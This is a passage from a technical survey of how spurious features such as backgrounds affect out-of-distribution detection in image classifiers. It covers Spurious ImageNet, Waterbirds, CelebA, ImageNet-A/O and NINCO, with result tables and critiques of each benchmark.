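Their method replaces single units with combinations of units. Let h(x) be the penultimate features and w_k the weights for class k. Multiplying them entry by entry gives ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ h(x), whose entries add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds perpendicular directions v_l along which ψ_k varies most among the training images of the class. The contribution of component l is

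α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) · ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

where ψ̄_k is the class average. The contributions of all the components add up to the logit, again apart from a constant, so each component accounts for an exact amount of evidence for the class.

To visualise a component, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a plain grey image and follow the gradient of α_l, limiting the total change to an ℓ2 norm of 30. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, this would change each pixel by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Since the grey image contains no object, anything recognisable in the result comes from the network. For one hummingbird component, the result showed a feeder but no bird. About 15% of the hummingbird training photos show the feeder, and another 15% show part of it.

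For each class, they visualised the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten whose visualisations the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. A researcher then marked a component as spurious if three conditions held:

- the visualisation mainly showed something outside the class
- the five training photos with the largest α_l all showed the same thing
- the heatmaps fell mostly off the class object

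The work took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person removed the disputed cases, 322 components in 233 classes remained, about 3% of the 10,000 inspected. The share is lower than in Salient ImageNet partly because the criteria are stricter.

To validate the components, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photos in OpenImages for ones with large α_l and kept those that showed the spurious feature but not the class object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photos for each of 100 features. Two people had to agree on each photo, and at least two of four classifiers (the robust one and three ordinary ones) had to assign it to the class.

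### A direct test of OOD detection

A photo of a feeder with no hummingbird is a spurious OOD input. Neuhaus and colleagues also use AUROC. For each class, the score is the classifier's probability for that class, the ID inputs are test photos of the real object, and the OOD inputs are photos of the spurious feature alone. The average AUROC over 100 classes was 63.0% for their robust network and between 74.8% and 88.2% for the ordinary networks trained only on the standard 1,000 classes. Larger training sets helped, and the best networks with the standard 1,000 outputs reached about 92%.

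A network can have a high AUROC and still mislabel many images. A ConvNeXt-L network, pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, had an AUROC of 93% for "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, but it labelled most of the handwriting photos "quill" (the paper gives both 71% and 76%). It gave them somewhat lower "quill" probabilities than real quills, so a detector with a suitable threshold could reject some of the mislabelled photos. For "puck", the AUROC was 69%, and the network labelled all the photos of the spurious feature "puck". The puck is tiny or out of view in many training photos, so the networks learned to recognise the players and the rink instead. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) found a similar pattern in *Hard ImageNet*, a set of 15 classes with very strong spurious cues, where the objects are smaller and less central than in a comparison dataset.

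Every photo had already fooled at least two of the four classifiers, so the test is harder than one using a random sample, and these percentages do not estimate how often an arbitrary photo of handwriting or a rink would fool a network. The test is lenient in another way, because a handwriting photo counts as a success whenever its "quill" probability is low. If a network confidently labels the photo "envelope", it passes, but a detector using maximum softmax probability would accept it as ID. Some photos also contain another trained class, such as a bee on the feeder, so they are OOD for "hummingbird" but not for the classifier as a whole.

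### The SpuFix correction

Because the components add up to the logit, one can remove a spurious component's support for the class directly. SpuFix, the correction by Neuhaus and colleagues, subtracts only the positive contributions:

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ_{l spurious} max(α_l(x), 0)

It needs no retraining. To apply it to another network, they find the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with α_l across the class's training photos, then remove that direction's positive contribution in the same way.

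| Network | ImageNet accuracy, before → after | AUROC on Spurious ImageNet, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% → 56.8% | 63.0% → 76.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% → 82.8% | 74.8% → 79.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 80.3% → 81.9% |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 88.2% → 90.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% → 87.0% | 91.0% → 91.3% |

SpuFix greatly improved some classes for the robust network. "Bookshop", whose spurious feature is a storefront, went from 33.2% to 93.2%. But the test photos had been chosen for their large α_l, the quantity that SpuFix cuts, so the result is partly circular. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected 30 more photos of feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags without using any network. The robust classifier assigned 21 of them to "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole", and SpuFix reduced this to 7. The sample is small,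 but it is good evidence that the robust network relied on these features in ordinary photos.

### What the perturbations contribute

Both methods find candidate features from activations and weights, then use the perturbation to visualize them. In Salient ImageNet, the perturbation mainly helps when heatmaps are unclear. It has a larger role in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, where it determines which ten components a person sees and has to show the spurious object. Neuhaus and colleagues say, though, that the components and their top training photos would in principle be enough to identify spurious features. Measuring what the perturbation adds would require people to label the same features with and without it.

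The gradient also cannot determine whether a feature is spurious. Flowers are core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly", and Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of their spurious features were core for some other class. People do not always agree either. For "groom", Salient ImageNet has four units with nearly the same top photos, but crowd workers labeled three of them spurious and one core by majority vote. Neuhaus and colleagues treat tree trunks as clearly spurious for "lumbermill", but someone else might consider logs part of what a lumbermill is. Both methods also depend on cues that a picture can show, and Singla and Feizi warn that theirs may miss cues such as gender or race.

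### Do ordinary classifiers use the same features?

A detector normally runs on an ordinary classifier, which is far more accurate than a robust one and may use different features. There is fairly strong evidence that ordinary networks also use the spurious features that the robust networks revealed. Ordinary networks that were not used to select the Spurious ImageNet photos, such as ResNet-101, still gave many of them high probabilities for the wrong class. Wang and colleagues compared each class's spurious gap between pairs of networks and found an average correlation of 0.69. They infer that the training data matter more than the training method. Part of that correlation could come from photos that are hard for every network, since each gap depends on only 20 photos.

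SpuFix gives weaker support. It raised the AUROC by 13.3 points on the robust network but usually by less than 3 on the others. The ordinary networks had less room to improve, and the matched direction may capture only part of how they represent the feature.

This evidence doesn't cover spurious features that only ordinary networks use. Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so a faint pattern from the camera used at the lake would probably never appear among the robust network's units. These methods can show that a feature is a problem, but a class with no reported spurious features may still have some. The unit-based method reports no spurious features, even visible ones, for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet.

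Later work looks for spurious features without using a robust network. *Corner Cases* (2025) paints the object out of ImageNet photos and runs an ordinary ConvNeXt on what is left. If the network still predicts the class correctly, the image must contain other cues for it. *SpurLens* (2025) tests language models that accept images, including GPT-4o-mini, and uses the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet as one of its datasets. For each class, it generates 32 candidate cues and keeps the one with the largest measured effect on the model. Both approaches test the model of interest directly, so they can find cues that a robust classifier would not use.

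## Waterbirds and CelebA: how spurious features break detection

In ImageNet, how often bird feeders appear with hummingbirds depends on the photos people took. To measure how much such a correlation harms a detector, researchers have to vary its strength while keeping the rest of the data the same. Ming and colleagues did this with three smaller datasets.

### How the tests work

The makers of Waterbirds cut birds out of photos and pasted them onto scenes of water or land from Places, a collection of scene photos. The correlation strength r is the share of each class that appears on its usual background:

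r = P(water | waterbird) = P(land | landbird)

At r = 0.5 the background carries no information about the label, and at r = 0.9 nine waterbirds in ten are on water. Ming and colleagues started with a ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on Waterbirds at r = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their spurious OOD inputs are Places images of water and land with no birds. The non-spurious inputs come from three standard image sets: SVHN (house numbers), LSUN and iSUN (both mostly scenes).

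In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the classifier separates grey hair from other hair colours, and the spurious feature is gender. Men make up 82.9% of the grey-haired training images, and women make up 82.9% of the rest. The spurious OOD inputs are bald men, who are the same gender as most of the grey-haired class but have no hair to classify.

The third dataset, ColorMNIST, has handwritten 0s and 1s on coloured backgrounds. Its spurious OOD inputs are other digits on the same colours.

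### Results by correlation strength

The Waterbirds results below use the energy score and average four training runs. The non-spurious columns also average the three image sets.

| r | Spurious: FPR95 | Spurious: AUROC | Non-spurious: FPR95 | Non-spurious: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 88.5% | 19.2% | 92.8% |
| 0.7 | 74.2% | 81.0% | 37.4% | 92.5% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 79.8% | 51.3% | 86.8% |

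The classifier used the background. On average, it labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird".

The effect of r on spurious FPR95 is less certain. Nearly all of the rise occurs between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7, and the standard deviation across runs is 12 to 13 points. With four runs per setting, the 14-point rise is only about 1.6 standard errors. The trend is clearer on ColorMNIST, where each digit has two usual colours out of four and r is the share of each, so r = 0.25 means no correlation. Spurious FPR95 rose from 5.4% at r = 0.25 to 13.5% at 0.35 and 30.5% at 0.45. On CelebA, Ming and colleagues could compare only r = 0.7 with r = 0.8, and FPR95 rose only from 70.2% to 71.3%.

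At r = 0.5, the top row of the table, the background is not a spurious feature, yet the detector still accepted about 60% of the empty scenes. Much of the difficulty on Waterbirds must therefore come from something else, probably how closely the scenes resemble the training images. The correlation also raised FPR95 more on the non-spurious sets (32 points) than on the empty scenes (about 15). Without a comparison with r = 0.5, a high FPR95 on empty water is weak evidence that a classifier relies on a spurious feature.

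### Why feature-based scores help mainly on non-spurious inputs

Ming and colleagues then compared several scores on the same kind of classifier, with r = 0.7 for Waterbirds and about 0.8 for CelebA. The Gram score checks whether pairs of features are active together in their usual proportions. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

| Score | Waterbirds, spurious | Waterbirds, non-spurious | CelebA, spurious | CelebA, non-spurious |
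|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.7% / 79.2% | 47.5% / 92.3% | 83.7% / 68.2% | 22.6% / 90.2% |
| Energy | 74.2% / 81.0% | 37.4% / 92.5% | 71.3% / 82.0% | 13.9% / 97.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4% / 82.7% | 0.8% / 99.5% | 78.8% / 83.1% | 2.3% / 98.9% |
| Gram | 58.3% / 87.3% | 0.7% / 99.7% | 81.2% / 68.6% | 3.1% / 99.0% |

The two feature-based scores, Mahalanobis and Gram, perform almost perfectly on the non-spurious tests. On the spurious tests, they help moderately on Waterbirds, but both have a higher FPR95 than the energy score on CelebA.

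Zhang and Ranganath (2023) offer an explanation in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A network's features describe the background as well as the bird. An image of a house number differs from the training images in both the background and bird features, while an image of empty water differs only in the bird features.

Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an ordinary training image to its class mean is then about 100, give or take 14. An OOD input shifted by 2 units in all 100 features has a squared distance of about 500, which is easy to detect, but one shifted by 2 units in only four features averages 116, which is well within the normal range.

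The performance of feature-based scores also depends on how they are computed. Ming and colleagues combined features from all layers, which requires some OOD images for tuning. Zhang and Ranganath used only the penultimate layer, and the Mahalanobis distance could then do worse than maximum softmax probability on Waterbirds.

### The theorem: invariant classifiers can still use the background

One possible remedy is to train on data from several environments in which the spurious feature relates to the label differently. The invariance condition requires features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Core features meet this condition, but Ming and colleagues prove that a combination of core and spurious features can meet it too.

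In their model the label y is +1 or −1, with η = P(y = 1). The core features z_inv and the spurious features z_e follow normal distributions:

z_inv ~ N(y·μ_inv, σ_inv² I)

z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I)

The core mean and variance are the same everywhere, while μ_e and σ_e² change with the environment e. The proof looks for a direction p, of length 1, along which the spurious features are equally informative in every environment:

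pᵀμ_e / σ_e² = β, for every e and some β > 0

This gives one equation per environment and one unknown per spurious feature, so with enough spurious features a solution exists. A classifier that receives z_inv and the single number pᵀz_e then has these optimal log-odds for y = 1:

(2/σ_inv²) μ_invᵀ z_inv + 2β pᵀz_e + log(η/(1−η))

None of the coefficients depends on the environment, so the classifier is invariant, but its middle term is pure background.

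Now take an OOD input whose content has no component along μ_inv, such as empty water. The core term is zero, and the probability of "waterbird" is

p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β pᵀz_e − log(η/(1−η))))

This probability equals any chosen confidence c between 0 and 1 when

pᵀz_e = (1/2β) · log( c(1−η) / (η(1−c)) )

The required value can be quite ordinary. With equally common classes, β = 1 and σ_e = 1, a confidence of 0.95 requires pᵀz_e = 1.47. For real waterbirds in that environment, pᵀz_e has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so nearly a third of them exceed 1.47.

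The result depends on several assumptions:

- There are two classes, and the features are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction.
- Core and spurious features are independent once the label is known.
- There are no more environments than spurious features, and the environments' spurious means are linearly independent.
- The classifier is the optimal linear one for z_inv and pᵀz_e.
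- The OOD input's content is orthogonal to μ_inv or, in a more general version, independent of the label and the spurious features.

The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training will find it. A further lemma makes it more plausible that training will, because a classifier that uses only the background can have a lower error than the best core-only classifier when the spurious signal is strong enough. The theorem also applies only to confidence. A distance-based score could still flag empty water if the two classes are far apart, because in this model empty water lies midway between them along the core features.

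Ming and colleagues tested five methods designed to make classifiers robust across environments or groups. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, FPR95 on the empty scenes was between 70.8% and 73.8%, compared with 74.2% for ordinary training. They see this as agreeing with the theorem, but Zhang and Ranganath explain it more simply by pointing out that each environment was a single background, so the methods were never trained on a changed relation between background and label. The theorem assumes environments in which that relation does change, so the experiment does not test it closely.

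### Nuisance-aware detection

Zhang and Ranganath call the spurious feature a nuisance, z, and remove its link with the label directly. Their method adapts an algorithm from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), which aimed at accurate classification rather than detection. Each training image gets the weight

p(y) / p(y | z)

With equal classes and r = 0.9, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each of the four combinations of bird and background then contributes a quarter of the total weight, so the background no longer predicts the label.

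Reweighting is enough for scores based on the classifier's outputs. For feature-based scores, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty on the mutual information between the nuisance and the pair formed by the features r(x) and the label:

loss = reweighted classification loss + λ · I(z; r(x), y)

The mutual information is zero only if the features carry no information about the background, either on their own or once the class is known. Zhang and Ranganath compute it on the reweighted data because background and label are correlated in the original data. There, a network that had to remove all information about the background would also lose much of its information about the bird.

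On Waterbirds with a correlation of 0.7, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC from 82.1% to 86.9%, with standard errors of about 1.6 points each. The best of the five methods that Ming and colleagues tried reached 82.9%. Reweighting also matched or improved output-based detection of non-spurious inputs. But 86.9% is slightly below the 88.5% that Ming and colleagues measured with no correlation at all. This comparison is rough because the two papers generated their data separately, and Zhang and Ranganath found that Waterbirds results vary with the random seed used to generate the data. Still, it fits the earlier point that much of the difficulty remains after the correlation is broken.

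The independence penalty was less reliable. It generally improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance, but not on the paper's version of ColorMNIST, and on CelebA at a correlation of 0.9 the results varied too much between runs to show a gain. It also takes a lot of compute, because estimating the mutual information requires retraining a second model after every classifier update.

The method requires class labels and some knowledge of the nuisance. The simplest form of that knowledge is a background label for each image, but a substitute can work. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, corrupt the meaningful part of each input so that a model trained on the remainder picks up the nuisance. Zhang and Ranganath kept only the outer border of each Waterbirds photo, which is mostly background, and got results similar to those with exact labels. Someone must already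 suspect the background to do this. Reweighting also requires examples of every combination of bird and background, so it can't help if the training set has no waterbirds on land.

### SPROD: separate prototypes for unusual images

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a method called SPROD that needs class labels but no background labels. It runs on the features of a pretrained network without training the network any further:

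1. Scale each training image's features to length 1, and average them within each class to get a prototype.
2. Assign every training image to the nearest prototype. Within each class, make one prototype from the correctly assigned images and one for each wrong class to which other images went.
3. Reassign each image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and recompute the averages.
4. Score a new image by its distance to the nearest prototype of any class.

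If most waterbirds are on water, the first waterbird prototype partly represents water. A waterbird on land may then be nearer to the landbird prototype, and this mistake shows that it belongs to a minority. If that minority had no prototype of its own, a waterbird on land could score as less in-distribution than empty water.

Zohrabi and colleagues tested SPROD on five datasets with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. Animals MetaCoCo consists of real animal photos, and each test leaves out two species as OOD. The table compares SPROD with three simpler scores, including KNN, which uses the distance to the nearest training images. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

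| Dataset | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | KNN | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, r = 0.9 | 62.3% / 87.9% | 90.2% / 49.2% | 98.6% / 4.8% | 98.8% / 4.7% |
| CelebA | 46.0% / 98.7% | 57.8% / 96.0% | 54.5% / 94.4% | 61.6% / 93.7% |
| UrbanCars | 38.5% / 97.3% | 91.8% / 39.0% | 91.1% / 42.5% | 97.4% / 19.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 79.7% / 83.8% | 62.9% / 93.0% | 79.7% / 79.9% | 82.1% / 70.1% |
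| Spurious ImageNet | 83.1% / 74.1% | 58.4% / 90.5% | 77.4% / 70.4% | 85.3% / 58.0% |

SPROD has the highest AUROC on all five, but on Waterbirds its refined prototypes improve on KNN by only 0.2 points. Most of the advantage there comes from measuring distances in the features of a pretrained network without training it further. Zohrabi and colleagues found that further training on Waterbirds, as Ming and colleagues had done, generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores. A network trained on ImageNet already recognises many birds, and further training on two classes may weaken those features in favour of the background. The detector may also be partly recognising composites, because the pasted birds may leave visible edges that an ordinary scene photo lacks.

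Methods that use adversarial directions therefore need to be compared with KNN on the original network as well as with scores from a retrained one. This includes ASCOOD, which also reports results on Waterbirds and CelebA. SPROD's refined prototypes make a larger difference on UrbanCars, where SPROD beats KNN by 6.3 points.

No method in the table performs well on CelebA. Replacing the ResNet-50 with ResNets of other sizes, or with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, left SPROD's AUROC between 61.4% and 63.6%. The test itself may be partly at fault, because its classes are blond and non-blond hair, and calling a bald man "non-blond" is reasonable. In the version used by Ming and colleagues, the effect of gender is hard to separate from that of age. Their classifier labelled 86.5% of the bald men "grey hair", which they attribute to gender, but bald men and people with grey hair also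 both tend to be older.

On Spurious ImageNet, SPROD improves on maximum softmax probability by only 2.2 points. Most spurious features in this dataset are tied to a single class, as feeders are to hummingbirds. The absence of a feeder doesn't make a hummingbird photo look like another class, so step 2 lacks the misclassifications it uses to find the minority group.

### Larger pretrained models and CLIP

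SPROD's average AUROC over the five datasets improved with stronger networks, from 83.0% with a ResNet-18 to 87.2% with DINOv2 and 90.1% with Swin-B, a larger, transformer-based network. Maximum softmax probability also improved, from 61.1% with the ResNet-18 to 70.8% with Swin-B, but remained far behind.

CLIP learns from captioned images and can classify a photo by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a landbird". Maximum Concept Matching uses the similarity to the closest phrase as its detection score, with no training on Waterbirds. It has a reported AUROC of 98.4% on Waterbirds, and SPROD reaches 99.0% with CLIP's image features. But Zohrabi and colleagues also list results of 90.3% and 93.3% for Maximum Concept Matching from other papers, so differences of a point or two between CLIP methods mean little.

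These scores don't show that CLIP is free of spurious features. A model that never trained on Waterbirds could not have learned its artificial correlation, and *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) argues that such skewed datasets are ineffective tests of pretrained models. CLIP may have learned similar correlations from its own data. According to *SAGE* (2025), if most captioned photos of landbirds show land, the phrase "a photo of a landbird" can become associated with the land. In an example from *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), CLIP predicts "water ouzel", a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water. *SpurLens* found that every image-reading language model it tested on Waterbirds was less accurate when the background did not match the bird, although the artificial look of the images may explain some of the errors.

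Photos that already mislead a pretrained model are a better test. *From What to How* (2025) measured how well CLIP separates real members of a class from spurious distractors, including 50 of the features that Neuhaus and colleagues identified in ImageNet. CLIP was more robust to these distractors than linear classifiers were, and larger CLIP models did better. CLIP did much worse when class names were ambiguous, such as "crane" for both the bird and the machine, or when images contained writing. A detector that relies on class names can therefore avoid being misled by some spurious backgrounds but still accept a photo of a building site as a bird.

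## ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O: natural images selected because models fail on them

Researchers can also collect photos that mislead a classifier without first guessing which cue is responsible. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They use "adversarial example" in a second sense, for photos that nobody has altered. Adversarial filtering starts from a large pool of photos and keeps those on which a model already fails, whereas PGD perturbs a single photo.

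### How the filtering works

ImageNet-A contains photos of known classes that a classifier mislabels. Hendrycks and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. Choose 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be serious. Calling a Persian cat a candle counts, but confusing two similar terriers does not.
2. Download photos with matching user labels from iNaturalist (a site for wildlife sightings), Flickr and DuckDuckGo.
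3. Run two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photo. Delete the photo if they label any crop correctly, or if either network gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
4. Keep at most 15 photos of any one confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled "lynx".
5. Select clear photos by hand that show only one of the classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photos for the dragonfly class. They kept the 8,925 that the networks misclassified, then limited how often the same confusion could appear, which left 1,452. From these they picked 80. The full ImageNet-A dataset has 7,500 photos, and they estimate that people label about 90% of them correctly.

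ImageNet-O contains photos of unknown classes that a classifier confidently assigns to known ones. The photos come from ImageNet-22K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed those classes, kept the remaining photos that a ResNet-50 gave a high maximum softmax probability, and chose 2,000 clear ones by hand. The ID inputs are test photos from 200 ImageNet classes.

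Earlier OOD test sets for ImageNet used textures, scenes or synthetic blobs, which a detector might reject for their general appearance. ImageNet-O avoids this by using photos from ImageNet-22K, which were collected in the same way as the ID photos. One shows a T. rex, which resembles the training class "triceratops".

### Why filtering might remove spurious cues

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that their method creates datasets with "limited spurious cues". If a classifier recognises cows by the green pasture around them, it labels a cow on a pasture correctly, so the filter removes the photo. This shortcut should fail on the photos that remain.

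Suppose a pool has 900 cows on grass and 100 on beaches, and the classifier recognises 98% of the first group and 60% of the second. The filter keeps only the images the classifier gets wrong, which leaves 18 cows on grass and 40 on beaches. The share on beaches rises from 10% to 69%, so the background is much less helpful. But nearly a third of the remaining cows are on grass, and the classifier missed them for some reason other than an unusual background.

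ImageNet-A can contain many spurious features, because the filter removes only cues that help the classifier, and a cue for the wrong class makes a photo more likely to be kept. After viewing tens of thousands of candidate photos, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that classifiers associate feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and dumpsters with garbage trucks.

The argument fits ImageNet-O even less well. An OOD photo has no correct label among the trained classes, so the filter keeps photos with strong evidence for some wrong class. That evidence could be a similar object or a familiar background, so filtering could increase the share of spurious OOD inputs. Nobody has labelled which feature misled the classifier in each photo, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues started from a known spurious feature when they built Spurious ImageNet.

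### The original results

Hendrycks and colleagues used maximum softmax probability as the detection score on ImageNet-O and measured performance with AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged photos that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD photos that the detector flags. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of OOD photos in the test, which here is 2,000 out of 12,000, or 16.67%.

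| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 2.17% | 16.20% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.68% | not reported |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 7.3% | not reported |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% | 21.86% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 18.00% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.90% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Ordinary classifiers correctly label about 90% or more of the usual test photos from the same 200 classes. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A slightly, by about 37 photos out of 7,500. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, was the best of the data augmentation methods. Hendrycks and colleagues say that augmentation hardly helped on ImageNet-O either, but give no figures.

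Changes in architecture helped more. Res2Net-152 modifies the building blocks of a ResNet, and DeiT-base is a transformer. DeiT's training also included an augmentation method that had raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about four points, so the architecture may not explain all of its improvement. Detection on ImageNet-O still improved only from slightly below chance to about eight points above it.

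When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the other 20% was still below 2%. This suggests that the photos do not share a simple cue that the network could quickly learn.

### How recent models score

ImageNet-A was once nearly impossible, but large pretrained networks now classify most of its images correctly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that, with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet-A was 86.9% for DINOv3, which learns from images without captions or labels, and 89.0% for Perception Encoder, which learns from captioned images. Perception Encoder scored 89.3% on the ordinary ImageNet validation set, almost the same as on ImageNet-A, although the comparison is inexact because ImageNet-A has fewer classes.

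These networks learned from far more images than the networks in the original tests did, so they may have seen similar photos before. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by deleting training images that were especially similar to those in common ImageNet-based test sets. CLIP models trained on the rest lost little accuracy, so similarity alone does not explain their results.

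A high score on ImageNet-A does not show that a network ignores backgrounds. CounterAnimal, a dataset described in *SwordBench* (2026), has photos of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings, and CLIP models are significantly less accurate on the uncommon ones. The background's share of that drop is disputed. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that spurious backgrounds cannot explain all of it, and *Concept Regions Matter* points to differences in viewpoint and object size, and to confusion between similar species.

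### Other reasons a photo can be hard

A classifier can also fail because the object is small or badly framed. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, enlarged each ImageNet-A photo and cropped it to the centre. This alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, so the classifier could already recognise some of the objects it had missed when they filled more of the image. Higher resolution may have similarly improved the recent results above, since those networks received images at 448 or 512 pixels a side instead of the usual 224.

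Cropping also removes much of the background, so the gain could be because the object was too small or because its surroundings were misleading. To separate these explanations, *Corner Cases* varies object size and background independently. It places objects such as dogs, at several sizes, on backgrounds from which a classifier can predict another class without seeing that class's object.

Filtering also concentrates label errors. Suppose 1% of the labels in a pool of 10,000 photos are wrong, and a classifier gets 90% of the correctly labelled photos right. Deleting every photo where the classifier agrees with the label leaves 990 correctly labelled photos and nearly all 100 of the mislabelled ones, so the share of mislabelled photos rises from 1% to about 9%.

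Manual checks reduce this problem but may not remove it. Taesiri and colleagues built a dataset, ImageNet-Hard, from photos that a CLIP model mislabelled under all 324 zoom settings they tried. They flagged 3,133 photos as ambiguous and removed 2,280 of them after student reviewers checked them. They still estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are wrong.

ImageNet-Hard also shows how much difficulty can depend on the filtering model. CLIP scored 1.86% on it, but AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 7.34% and a ResNet-50 scored 14.74%. On ordinary ImageNet photos, CLIP is about 19 points more accurate than AlexNet, so some photos must be in the dataset because of weaknesses particular to that CLIP model.

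This is a smaller problem for ImageNet-A. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored only 2.17%, and older networks with other designs did about as badly (AlexNet scored 1.77% and VGG-19 scored 2.11%). These failures are good evidence that the networks share a weakness, but they don't show what it is. Networks trained on the same photos may learn the same spurious features, but they may also all have trouble recognizing a tiny object.

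### ID objects in OOD test sets

A detector that classifies a photo from an OOD test set as in-distribution (ID) may be correct, because the photo may contain an ID object. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, define an OOD photo for ImageNet as one that contains no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random photos from each of several common test sets and left out the unclear cases. In ImageNet-O, 20.2% of the photos contained an ID object.

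Some of these errors come from the class names. The source collection has a class for analytical balances, which are a kind of scale, and "scale" is an ImageNet class. Other errors come from additional objects in the photo. One photo from another test set shows a flying fox, which is OOD, with oranges in the background. A strong classifier recognised the oranges, which counted as a false acceptance. A weaker ResNet-50 was scored as successful because it predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence.

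ImageNet-O's filter tends to select photos containing ID objects, because a classifier should be confident when it recognises a trained class. Manual selection probably removed many of these photos, since the other four test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K had higher shares of ID photos, up to 53.4%. The 20.2% figure may also overstate the problem for the original test, which uses only 200 ID classes. A photo with an object from one of the other 800 classes is ID by Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition but OOD for a 200-class detector.

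Contamination at this level limits how well a detector can score. If a perfect detector treated the 20.2% like ordinary ID photos, it would accept 95% of them at the FPR95 threshold, and its measured FPR95 would be about 19%. Its AUROC would be about 90%, because it would rank the contaminated photos no differently from ordinary ID photos. A gain or loss of a few points on ImageNet-O could therefore come from how a detector handles ID objects. The dataset is still in use, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it a valuable benchmark.

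Other popular test sets were more contaminated, with ID objects in 59.5% of the photos from Places and 57.0% of those from Species, a set of wildlife photos. More than 85% of the Species photos that one strong detector appeared to accept wrongly contained an ID object. Removing the contaminated photos also improved the results for Mahalanobis distance more than those for maximum softmax probability, so the contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

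### NINCO: a test set checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 photos in 64 OOD classes. They checked every photo themselves, using a classifier's five most likely labels as a reminder of what to look for, and removed any photo that showed or might show an ID object.

The table gives the average FPR95 over the 64 classes. ViT-B is a transformer, and KNN is the nearest-neighbour distance method that did very well on Waterbirds.

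| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 51.9% | 27.5% | 62.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 47.2% | 49.6% | 51.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet only | 64.7% | 65.8% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 72.4% | 85.9% | 77.9% |

The Mahalanobis distance gave the best result in the study with the first network but was worse than maximum softmax probability with the other three. KNN was worse than maximum softmax probability with all four. CLIP with Maximum Concept Matching, another method that did well on Waterbirds, had an FPR95 of 67.1% with the larger of two models and 79.8% with the smaller. Methods that do well on Waterbirds evidently do not do well on every kind of OOD input.

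The hardest NINCO classes show that a detector can fail without relying on a spurious feature. The best detector accepted as in-distribution 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they confuse with bagels. Donuts and bagels have similar shapes, so a detector that relies on shape, a core feature, could make this error.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested simple synthetic images. With the ImageNet-only ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black image as in-distribution, although such an image contains neither a bagel nor anything that usually appears with one. Selecting difficult photos would not reveal this failure, because the pool contains no plain black images.

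### What selected photos and perturbations can measure

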